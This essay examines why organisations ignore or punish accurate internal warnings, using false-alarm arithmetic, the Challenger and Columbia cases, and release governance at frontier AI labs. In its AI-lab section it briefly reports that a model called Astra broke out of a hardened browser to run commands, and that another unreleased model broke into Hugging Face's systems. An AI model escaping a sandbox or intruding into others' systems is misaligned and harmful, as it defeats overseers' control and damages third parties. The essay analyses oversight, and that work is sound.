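# Why institutions punish accurate internal warnings, and what this means for escalation at AI labs

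## Warnings, false alarms and retaliation

An internal warning is a statement from one member of an organisation to others that a planned or current course of action risks serious harm. Engineers, soldiers, nurses and accountants give such warnings, and many lead to a quiet correction that outsiders never hear about. A few became famous because the organisation went ahead and the harm followed. In January 1986, for example, engineers argued on a teleconference against launching the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart the next day. Researchers in management, psychology, sociology and law have spent decades studying why organisations disregard such warnings and why they sometimes retaliate against the people who give them. The same questions now arise at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, where the people testing a model may think it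 dangerous while the company's finances and reputation depend on its release.

To escalate a warning means to pass it upward or sideways to someone with the authority to act on it. The defined routes for doing this, such as a manager, a hotline, a safety committee, the board or a regulator, are called reporting channels. Escalation overlaps with whistleblowing. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) supplied the definition of whistleblowing that researchers use most, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. That person can be inside the organisation, so an employee who goes to the board is blowing the whistle as much as one who goes to a newspaper, though most people don't use the word that way. The definition is too narrow in another respect. An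 engineer who warns that a seal will fail in the cold may be accusing nobody of wrongdoing, so whistleblowing has to cover disclosures of danger too.

People tend to report concerns internally first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found this pattern across six AI and technology cases with publicly named whistleblowers. Beri (2026) likewise found in 30 case studies that whistleblowers moved towards more independent, outside recipients as the process went on.

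Retaliation means harming someone for giving a warning. It may be open, like dismissal, demotion or a legal threat, or quiet, like leaving someone out of important meetings. The motive is often hard to establish, because an employer can nearly always point to some other reason, and sometimes that reason is true.

### Four fates of a warning

Some warnings never reach the person who makes the decision. For example, an engineer may tell a supervisor, who softens the warning into a line on a slide that someone else later drops. Sometimes the decision-maker hears the warning but does not believe it, because they think the data are thin or that the colleague who raised it always worries. A decision-maker may also believe the warning but overrule it because they judge the risk worth taking. And an organisation may punish the person who gave the warning.

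An institution can punish someone for a warning regardless of how else it responds. A company may even fix the fault and then push out the person who reported it.

Retaliation can come before or after a disaster, and the timing affects whether the institution is punishing someone for being right. Suppose a firm dismisses an engineer in March over a warning, and the part fails in June. In March nobody could tell that the warning was accurate, so the firm was punishing dissent, delay, or what looked to the managers like poor judgement. After the failure everyone knows that the engineer was right, and the engineer's testimony to an inquiry may be evidence against the firm. A dismissal at that point has a different motive, and only that kind of dismissal can easily be described as punishment for being right.

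From outside, an unanswered memo looks the same whether nobody read it, someone read it and thought it wrong, or someone thought it right and went ahead anyway. But these cases need different remedies. A hotline helps when a warning would otherwise get lost in the middle of the hierarchy, but not when the chief executive has already read and rejected it. A law against dismissal protects the salary of an engineer who gives a warning, but may not stop the launch. Better evidence might persuade a decision-maker who doubts the danger, but one who already believes the danger is real needs a different incentive or a superior who can overrule them.

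Overruling a warning is also, sometimes, the correct decision.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened, and when it is raised it looks just like a true warning. Suppose, as an invented example, that an organisation makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of which would end in disaster if carried out. Its staff are fairly good at spotting danger and warn about 16 of the 20. They also wrongly warn about 98 of the 980 safe decisions, or one in ten.

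| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff warn | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Staff do not warn | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings (14%) are correct, but the warnings are still quite informative. Before anyone speaks, the chance that a given decision is dangerous is 2%. A warning raises it to 14%, and silence lowers it to under 0.5% (4 in 886). Even so, a manager who sees about six in seven warnings prove wrong may well conclude that staff habitually raise false alarms.

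Whether to stop depends on what stopping costs. Call the cost of a delay *C* and the cost of a disaster *D*, and assume for simplicity that stopping always prevents the disaster. Stopping on every warning then costs 114*C* and saves 16*D*, so it pays when

16*D* > 114*C*, or *D* > 7.1*C*.

The organisation should stop for every warning, even though most are wrong, if the disaster would do more than about 7 times as much harm as the delay.

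Suppose that the manager who decides bears the whole cost of a delay (the missed deadline, the angry customer) but only a tenth of the cost of a disaster, because the rest falls on passengers, shareholders or the public. The manager then gains from heeding the warnings only if 16 × *D*/10 > 114*C*, or *D* is more than about 71*C*. If *D* is between about 7*C* and 71*C*, the manager goes ahead even though everyone taken together would be better off stopping. For example, if a delay costs 1 and a disaster costs 30, heeding all 114 warnings costs 114 and saves 480. The manager bears the full 114 but gets only 48 of the saving, so even a competent, honest manager goes ahead. This happens because the two shares are unequal. A manager who bore a tenth of both costs would stop once *D* exceeded about 7*C*, the same threshold as for everyone taken together.

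The threshold depends heavily on how rare the danger is. With 2 dangerous decisions in 1,000 instead of 20, and equally perceptive staff, fewer than 2% of warnings are correct, and the disaster has to be about 63 times as harmful as the delay before stopping is worthwhile. So someone who overrules warnings about very rare dangers is not obviously wrong. Investigating warnings before acting on them lowers the threshold. If a quick investigation is a tenth as harmful as a full delay and reliably separates true alarms from false ones, the organisation runs 114 checks but delays only 16 times, and the threshold drops from 7.1 to 1.7. Real checks are less reliable than that.

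Frontier labs face a similar calculation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for the gravest risks from its models, commits it to building tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of real dangers that a test catches, 80% in the example above. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which was 14%. Making a given test more sensitive usually raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If a disaster costs $200 billion and a warning has a 14% chance of being right, stopping is worthwhile when the delay costs less than about $28 billion. For an executive who bears the full cost of the delay but only a tenth of the cost of the disaster, the threshold is $2.8 billion. The 14% is invented, though,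 and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about how likely a warning is to be right.

### Why a heeded warning is rarely proved right

When a warning leads to a delay and a fix, no disaster happens. A false alarm also ends without a disaster, so the person who spoke up can rarely show that the warning was accurate.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 is an example. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, which roughly means that a model can find unknown security flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Nobody knew yet whether the concern was correct. By 1 September, more testing had confirmed it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of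 a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it added safeguards, then released the model on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

So the warning about what Astra could do was right, but later evidence is unlikely to show whether anyone would have been harmed on the original schedule. The downsides of caution are much easier to see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) records a two-week pause in one kind of training, a longer hold on the largest planned run, and "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of this disruption came from a separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

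On the table's figures, equally good staff look very different depending on whether their organisation heeds their warnings. An organisation that ignores every warning suffers 20 disasters, and investigators who go back through the files find a warning before 16 of them. The investigators have no reason to open the files on the 980 decisions that went well, which contain the 98 false alarms, so the staff look close to infallible. An organisation that heeds every warning suffers only the 4 disasters that nobody foresaw. Its records show 114 warnings with no disaster after any of them, and 4 disasters with no warning before them, so a careless reader would conclude that its staff cannot predict danger at all.

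This is a selection problem. After a disaster, people look for the warnings that came before it, but nothing prompts a similar search for false alarms. Warnings could precede 80% of disasters even if only 14% of warnings were right, and a history of disasters can reveal only the first figure. Figures on retaliation can have a similar bias. Whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57–67% of the cases Beri studied, but case studies draw on cases that people have heard about, and these rarely include employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem.

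Knowing the outcome may also change how people read an old warning. In 1975 the psychologist Fischhoff reported three experiments on this in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. People who learned that an event had happened tended to see it as having been more or less inevitable, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". The work owed a good deal to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. As Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias*, Wohlstetter analyzed how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack. Fischhoff distinguished this bias from what people really can learn from an outcome.

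The experimental support for hindsight bias is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeat studies, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, using 890 participants to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment. The other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The selection problem, however, does not depend on hindsight bias. Seeing only the files on disasters would mislead even a reader with a perfect memory and no biases. Judging a past warning fairly requires some idea of what else the decision-maker had to deal with at the time, and of how often similar warnings had come to nothing.

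### How a frontier lab decides on a release

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say over a release. Under OpenAI's framework, staff test the model and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. The board may reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until it is satisfied, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Any employee can raise a concern that the company is breaking the framework or applying it badly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.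 They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints part of the board. They need the approval of both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Neither company's policy lets an ordinary employee stop a release by objecting to it.

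OpenAI's side of this may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was also disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

Whether a warning stops a project depends a good deal on who bears the burden of proof, those who want to proceed or those who want to stop. A warning with a 14% chance of being right will always lose if the objectors must show that disaster is likely, but it will usually win if the other side must show that the model is safe. OpenAI has shifted some of its rules towards the second arrangement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the company reports treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when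 it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. During training, its monitoring system pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In late September 2026 the company went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. These rules govern how OpenAI classifies and trains its models, but the chief executive still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release.

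## The Challenger launch and the engineers who opposed it

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after it launched on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Burning gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather because the cold might stop the joints' rubber seals from working. Their managers backed them at first and then overruled them, and the NASA officials in charge of the launch never heard about the argument. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* came out that June and includes long extracts from the testimony.

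NASA cleared each launch through four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were at the bottom, Level IV. Project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama were at Level III. They included Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, and his boss, Stanley Reinartz. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, at headquarters, headed Level I.

### The joint and its seals

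Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At the "field joints" between them, the lip of one segment slotted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings running around the booster sealed the gap, the second as a backup. Putty was meant to keep hot gas off the rubber. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the first O-ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second.

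A test in 1977 showed that the pressure also bent the metal parts away from each other, which widened the gap. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said it was unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He wrote two memos objecting to it, which a branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

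NASA graded parts by what would happen if they failed. A part whose failure could destroy the shuttle was "Criticality 1R" if it had a backup and "Criticality 1" if it did not. The joint was first graded 1R. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup, a second O-ring, might not seal once the joint had opened, and changed the grade to 1. The joint now violated a NASA rule requiring backups, so headquarters signed a waiver less than a week before the next flight. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

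Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. Thiokol calculated that the burning could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In its tests, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so the flights continued with a margin of 5 or 6%. Then, on a flight in April 1985, the first O-ring in a nozzle joint, further down the booster, burned to a depth of 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup O-ring held, but the gas had damaged it too.

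In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on a problem that someone had to resolve or explain before the shuttle flew again. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Challenger flew without even a waiver on record, because five days before the launch someone at Marshall had wrongly marked the problem as closed. The mistake began with a letter asking to close the problem, written by Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the booster motor, who argued against the launch seven weeks later. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that the regular reviews were taking up a lot of time when nobody had anything to add.

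Senior managers did know about the burning itself. Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on it in August 1985, and the Rogers Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the presenters also told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, was more worried. After a flight in January 1985, the coldest so far, with O-rings at 53°F, he had inspected the boosters and found jet-black soot that had blown past the first seal. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had in April, whether it held would be a "jump ball", and that people would die if it failed. The Online Ethics Center's copy of the memo lists McDonald as a recipient.

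Boisjoly's memo asked for a dedicated team to fix the seals, and Lund announced one three weeks later, but the team had trouble getting help from the rest of the company. In October Robert Ebeling, another manager on the project, began a report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" Ebeling had come to think Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, but he testified that he had said so "not to the right people". According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), nobody suggested grounding the fleet.

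### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. McDonald, who was at the launch site in Florida, asked the engineers in Utah to work out the lowest temperature at which they would launch. He testified to the Rogers Commission that he wanted engineers, not the programme's managers, to make this decision.

NASA officials understood Thiokol differently on a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, heard a recommendation to delay and advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich and bring in William Lucas, the director of Marshall. Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into. He told Lucas about the concern that evening but did not tell Aldrich.

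The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold stiffens rubber, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The O-ring would take longer to seal. For about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the backup O-ring could probably still catch a leak, but after that the joint might have opened too far. Thiokol had tested the effect of temperature in 1985 by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes.

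Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had let through much more soot. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

Mulloy disputed the reasoning, objecting that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was in effect proposing one on the eve of a launch. He also said something about having to wait until April, though he thought only the people with him in Florida had heard it. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, was "appalled" at the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president responsible for the boosters, at first stood by the engineers,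 but then asked for five minutes off the line.

The break lasted half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the rocket casings, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men gave up when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision.

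Their reasons had some merit. In tests, an O-ring had still sealed after losing about three times as much rubber as was burned away on the coldest flight, and the managers expected the backup to hold if the first seal was slow. But the tests showed only how much damage a seal could survive, and Boisjoly and Thompson doubted that the seal would form in time.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly felt defeated, but testified that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz, and said he would not want to have to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him it was not his concern. NASA has since written rules for recording dissent.

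### The reversed burden of proof

Contractors normally had to convince Marshall that their hardware was ready to fly. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had instead ended up trying to prove that evening that the motor would not work, and had been unable to. He said he did not notice this reversal until several days later, though Boisjoly had felt it during the call.

No engineer could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that most of Challenger's joints held. Five of the six field joints on the two boosters did not fail, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that cold joints always leak would have been wrong.

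It is less clear how much pressure NASA applied. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Hardy thought the questioning was much like that before earlier flights, and he may well have been right. But while tough questions make a launch safer when the contractor wants to fly, they add pressure to launch when the contractor wants to wait, even if nobody gives an order.

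### Why the objection stopped at Marshall

Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to escalate the matter to Aldrich. He and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained the omission by saying that the seals were a Level III issue, that Level III had resolved it, and that the launch broke no rule. Once Thiokol had changed its recommendation, there was formally no disagreement left to escalate.

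The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the people in charge had known everything. The launch director said much the same, though that is easy to say after an accident. The conduct of Lucas, a senior official who did hear about the objection, gives some reason to doubt this. At about 5 a.m. he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. He also saw Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch, considered the matter settled, and did not tell Aldrich or Moore, who were outside his reporting line. After the hearings Lucas still held that the process was not flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

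The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have passed the concern up, and found that Reinartz may have broken NASA policy by not reporting the call. But it thought the main problem was poor technical decisions rather than poor communication, because senior people at NASA and Thiokol had plenty of information about the joint and still made poor decisions for years. The August 1985 briefing supports the committee's view. A phone call to Aldrich might have saved Challenger, but the shuttle would have kept flying with the same joint on warmer days.

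### What the flight records could have shown

That night, the managers compared launch temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
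|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If the seven flights with damage had been a random selection from the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose after the fact where to divide the flights.

In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. The University of Waterloo has used its introduction to teach students what can go wrong when people judge a trend from part of the data. The three used logistic regression, which in its simplest form fits the equation

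log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*,

where *p* is the probability of damage and *T* is the temperature. If *b* is negative, damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They found strong evidence that temperature mattered. They then estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F. The 13% is quite uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight.

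On these figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was worth it if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a delay, which it obviously was. But the launch had perhaps an 87% chance of going well, so even with this analysis the engineers could not have proved that the joint would fail.

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in his 1997 book *Visual Explanations* that the engineers reached the right conclusion but used the wrong charts, and that a single plot of O-ring damage against temperature would have made the danger plain. Boisjoly and three co-authors, led by the philosopher Wade Robison, replied in 2002 that Tufte's plot showed the wrong kind of damage, used temperatures the engineers did not have, and confused air temperature with O-ring temperature.

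Tufte has a point about the presentation, which included a test at 30°F that the managers then used as a reason to launch. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that the test rig could not show whether a joint would seal, and that he would have left the test out if he'd had the chance. But it seems unfair to put most of the blame on charts that the engineers made in a few hours. NASA and Thiokol had a year after the cold flight of January 1985 to compare damage with temperature across all flights, and the Rogers Commission found that neither had done so.

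### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

McDonald and Boisjoly complained of treatment that began after they testified about the accident. McDonald told the Rogers Commission in May 1986 that after his February testimony, Thiokol had removed him as director of the motor project, given his staff to someone else, and put him on scheduling. A new general manager later made him director of special projects. Boisjoly had the title of seal coordinator but felt the company was keeping him away from NASA. Rogers asked McDonald whether he had in effect been "punished for being right", and McDonald felt he had. Rogers said the company should have promoted both men.

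The evidence on motive is mixed. Kilminster knew of no demotion, and the company had moved him too. Thompson, who had opposed the launch as firmly as Boisjoly, kept his job. Ebeling lost the seal team to another manager. He was told that he had too much work and the other manager had too little, which he found logical at the time.

Still, Thiokol itself tied the moves to the testimony. Its chairman, Charles Locke, told Congress in June that McDonald had spoken harshly about NASA and that the company wanted him in a job with less contact with the agency. It had similar worries about Boisjoly. Locke said that nobody had meant to punish them. But an employer can retaliate without meaning to punish, and Thiokol had sidelined two people because of what they told investigators, to protect its relationship with a customer.

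Washington reacted quickly. More than 30 Democratic senators signed a letter of protest, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. Locke made matters worse by telling the Wall Street Journal that things would be different after the commission reported, because the company did not pay people to go around the country "gossiping". He later apologised.

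Thiokol then announced that it had restored both men, and Locke told Congress that a task force under McDonald would lead the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly disputed this in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. He wrote that McDonald only got his old job back, that top managers ran the redesign, and that some people who had kept quiet won promotions. He also wrote that Ed Garrison, the head of Thiokol's aerospace business, had ordered his isolation from NASA and had scolded him for exposing the company's problems by giving his memos to the commission. Some colleagues blamed the two men for hurting the company. Boisjoly went on sick leave in July 1986 and qualified for long-term disability pay the following January. This is Boisjoly's account, but Locke's testimony is consistent with the part about his isolation from NASA.

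Outside pressure got both men their positions back within weeks, at least officially, but Boisjoly's colleagues and managers still did not want to work with him.

### Normalization of deviance

One explanation for the launch is that managers knew about the danger and gambled because they cared more about the schedule and the contract. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's push for 24 flights a year had led directly to unsafe launches, and admitted that Congress had added to the pressure. In its papers for a flight review in February 1985, Thiokol wrote only "accept risk" about the possibility of losing the seal.

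In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers were mostly following NASA's rules and sincerely thought the joint was safe enough. She called what went wrong "normalization of deviance". A group sees something its design does not allow for, studies it, decides it is tolerable, and then treats it as normal. It judges the next, slightly worse case against the new normal. At first the O-rings were not supposed to burn at all. Then 0.053 inches of erosion was acceptable, and then anything up to a calculated limit of 0.090. Feynman compared the process to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the risk seem lower than people had thought.

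Vaughan's account explains why engineers went along with so much of this. McDonald asked NASA to close the problem in December 1985, and Boisjoly had a rationale for continuing to fly in normal weather. Her account explains the final evening less well, when the people who knew the joint best were telling their managers to stop. The managers must have noticed that this was unusual, but years of burned O-rings and safe landings can explain why the objection did not convince them. They knew they were taking a risk and had come to think of it as small.

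Which explanation is closer to the truth matters because the remedies differ. Better incentives or a boss's veto may restrain managers who gamble knowingly, but managers who have grown used to a problem need someone new to it to review it, or a limit they cannot move. The commission asked Kilminster whether he had been willing to go beyond Thiokol's data to launch Challenger. He said yes, and that the company had been willing to since the first flight, because every launch extended the data a little. Seventeen years later, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia compared the two accidents at length.

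## The Columbia flight and the refused requests for images

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people on board. About 82 seconds after the launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and punched through a carbon panel on the front edge of the left wing. On the way down, hot air got in through the hole and melted the aluminium inside. Engineers had seen the strike on film the day after launch, and NASA staff and contractors asked three times for military pictures of the wing but never got any. The fullest account of why the requests failed is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which draws on more than 200 formal interviews and on emails, logs and meeting transcripts from the flight.

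### The foam strike and the Debris Assessment Team

NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it did on most flights. On about one flight in ten, a large piece came off the left "bipod ramp", near where the tank joined the shuttle. Every shuttle hit by foam had landed safely, and managers came to see the damage as routine repair work, much as they had with the O-rings. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large piece hit a booster. The group that reviewed launch film wanted to class this as a formal anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve before flying again. Managers instead asked the tank project to look into the cause, and let the deadline for doing so slip until after Columbia's planned return.

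The film reviewers had never seen a strike as large as Columbia's, and no camera showed the damage. One failed to keep the shuttle in view, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team to assess the damage. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the team.

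Under NASA's procedures, the team should have been a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place under the shuttle managers, but nobody gave it that status. It had little contact with the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, and its only guidance was a deadline of 24 January. Managers had already decided on 17 January, before any analysis, that the strike was not a safety problem.

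### Three requests and one cancellation

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the film reviewers | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center |
| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance, because of concerns from his staff on the team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration |
| 21 January | Rocha, for the whole team | Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson Space Center |

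All three requests bypassed the official route, which ran through the Mission Management Team to a flight controller who dealt with the military. Hale told Page he would look into it, but did not phone the Defense Department until 22 January, when he called someone other than the designated contact. He also asked Mission Control to make the request official. Austin had phoned a different military office the day before. He said he was only gathering information, but the officer there treated the call as a request and started working on it.

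Rocha's email asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The team sent the request through Rocha's engineering department, largely because the mission's managers had taken little part in the team's work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this route made the request seem interesting to engineers rather than necessary for the flight.

On 22 January Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the calls to the military. According to the Board's reconstruction, Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30 that morning, about 90 minutes after NASA had asked the military to start preparing, a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request and said that NASA had found resources of its own.

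Inside NASA, the reasons for refusing the images were different. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that even if the pictures showed damage, nobody could do anything about it, and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt the science experiments. The Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

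Ham's order was a response to Hale's and Austin's calls, but the engineers took it as a final answer to their own request. They had one more chance to get images on 23 January, when Barbara Conte of Mission Control offered to try her own department's channels. The Board reports that Rocha declined because the managers had already decided and he had no definitive data to change their minds, but a NASA presentation on his role describes a second attempt, at his request, to get pictures through Mission Control. Either way, LeRoy Cain, the flight director for re-entry, checked with a colleague and declared the matter "a dead issue".

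Near the end of the flight, the military offered to take pictures of the shuttle. William Readdy, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, recorded that he accepted on 29 January on condition that the pictures did not interfere with the mission, but nobody took any. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that a top headquarters official had turned down an Air Force agency's offer, which may be a blunter account of the same conversation.

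### The "mandatory" need and Rocha's unsent email

A manager at United Space Alliance had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but to show that it was mandatory, they had to show that the damage was dangerous, and they wanted the pictures to find out whether it was.

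The burden of proof fell on the people who were worried, as it had before Challenger. But Thiokol's engineers had wanted to stop a launch, while Rocha's team only wanted images of the wing, and it makes little sense to demand near-certainty before allowing a quick check.

Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom the managers trusted, asked the Boeing analysts on the team why they wanted pictures. They told him that something the size of a large cooler had hit the shuttle at 500 miles an hour. When he pressed them, they said that if something went terribly wrong, people with pictures would at least know what had happened. The team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation for managers, then dropped the idea.

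On the afternoon of 22 January, Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned that severe damage in the worst place could be gravely dangerous, asked to speak to the director of engineering before the managers' next meeting, and cited the NASA posters telling staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. CBS News reported that it became public after the accident, when NASA released hundreds of pages of emails.

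Rocha told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with Shack and would defer to management's judgement. His managers knew the technical point, because he had emailed them that morning that the analysis would remain very uncertain without better pictures, but they did not see how strongly he felt about it.

### How the uncertainty got lost

Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage by calculation. Boeing had a program called Crater, based on a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids, that predicted how deep a piece of debris would go into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

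*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *τ*^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth, and *V* is the foam's speed at right angles to the tile. *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the foam's length, diameter and density. *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *τ* are the tile's strength and density. For two pieces of foam with the same shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to *d*, so a piece with 400 times the volume should go about 7 times as deep.

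Nobody knew whether that was true of large pieces. Boeing and NASA had checked Crater only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and nobody asked the more experienced engineers in California for help.

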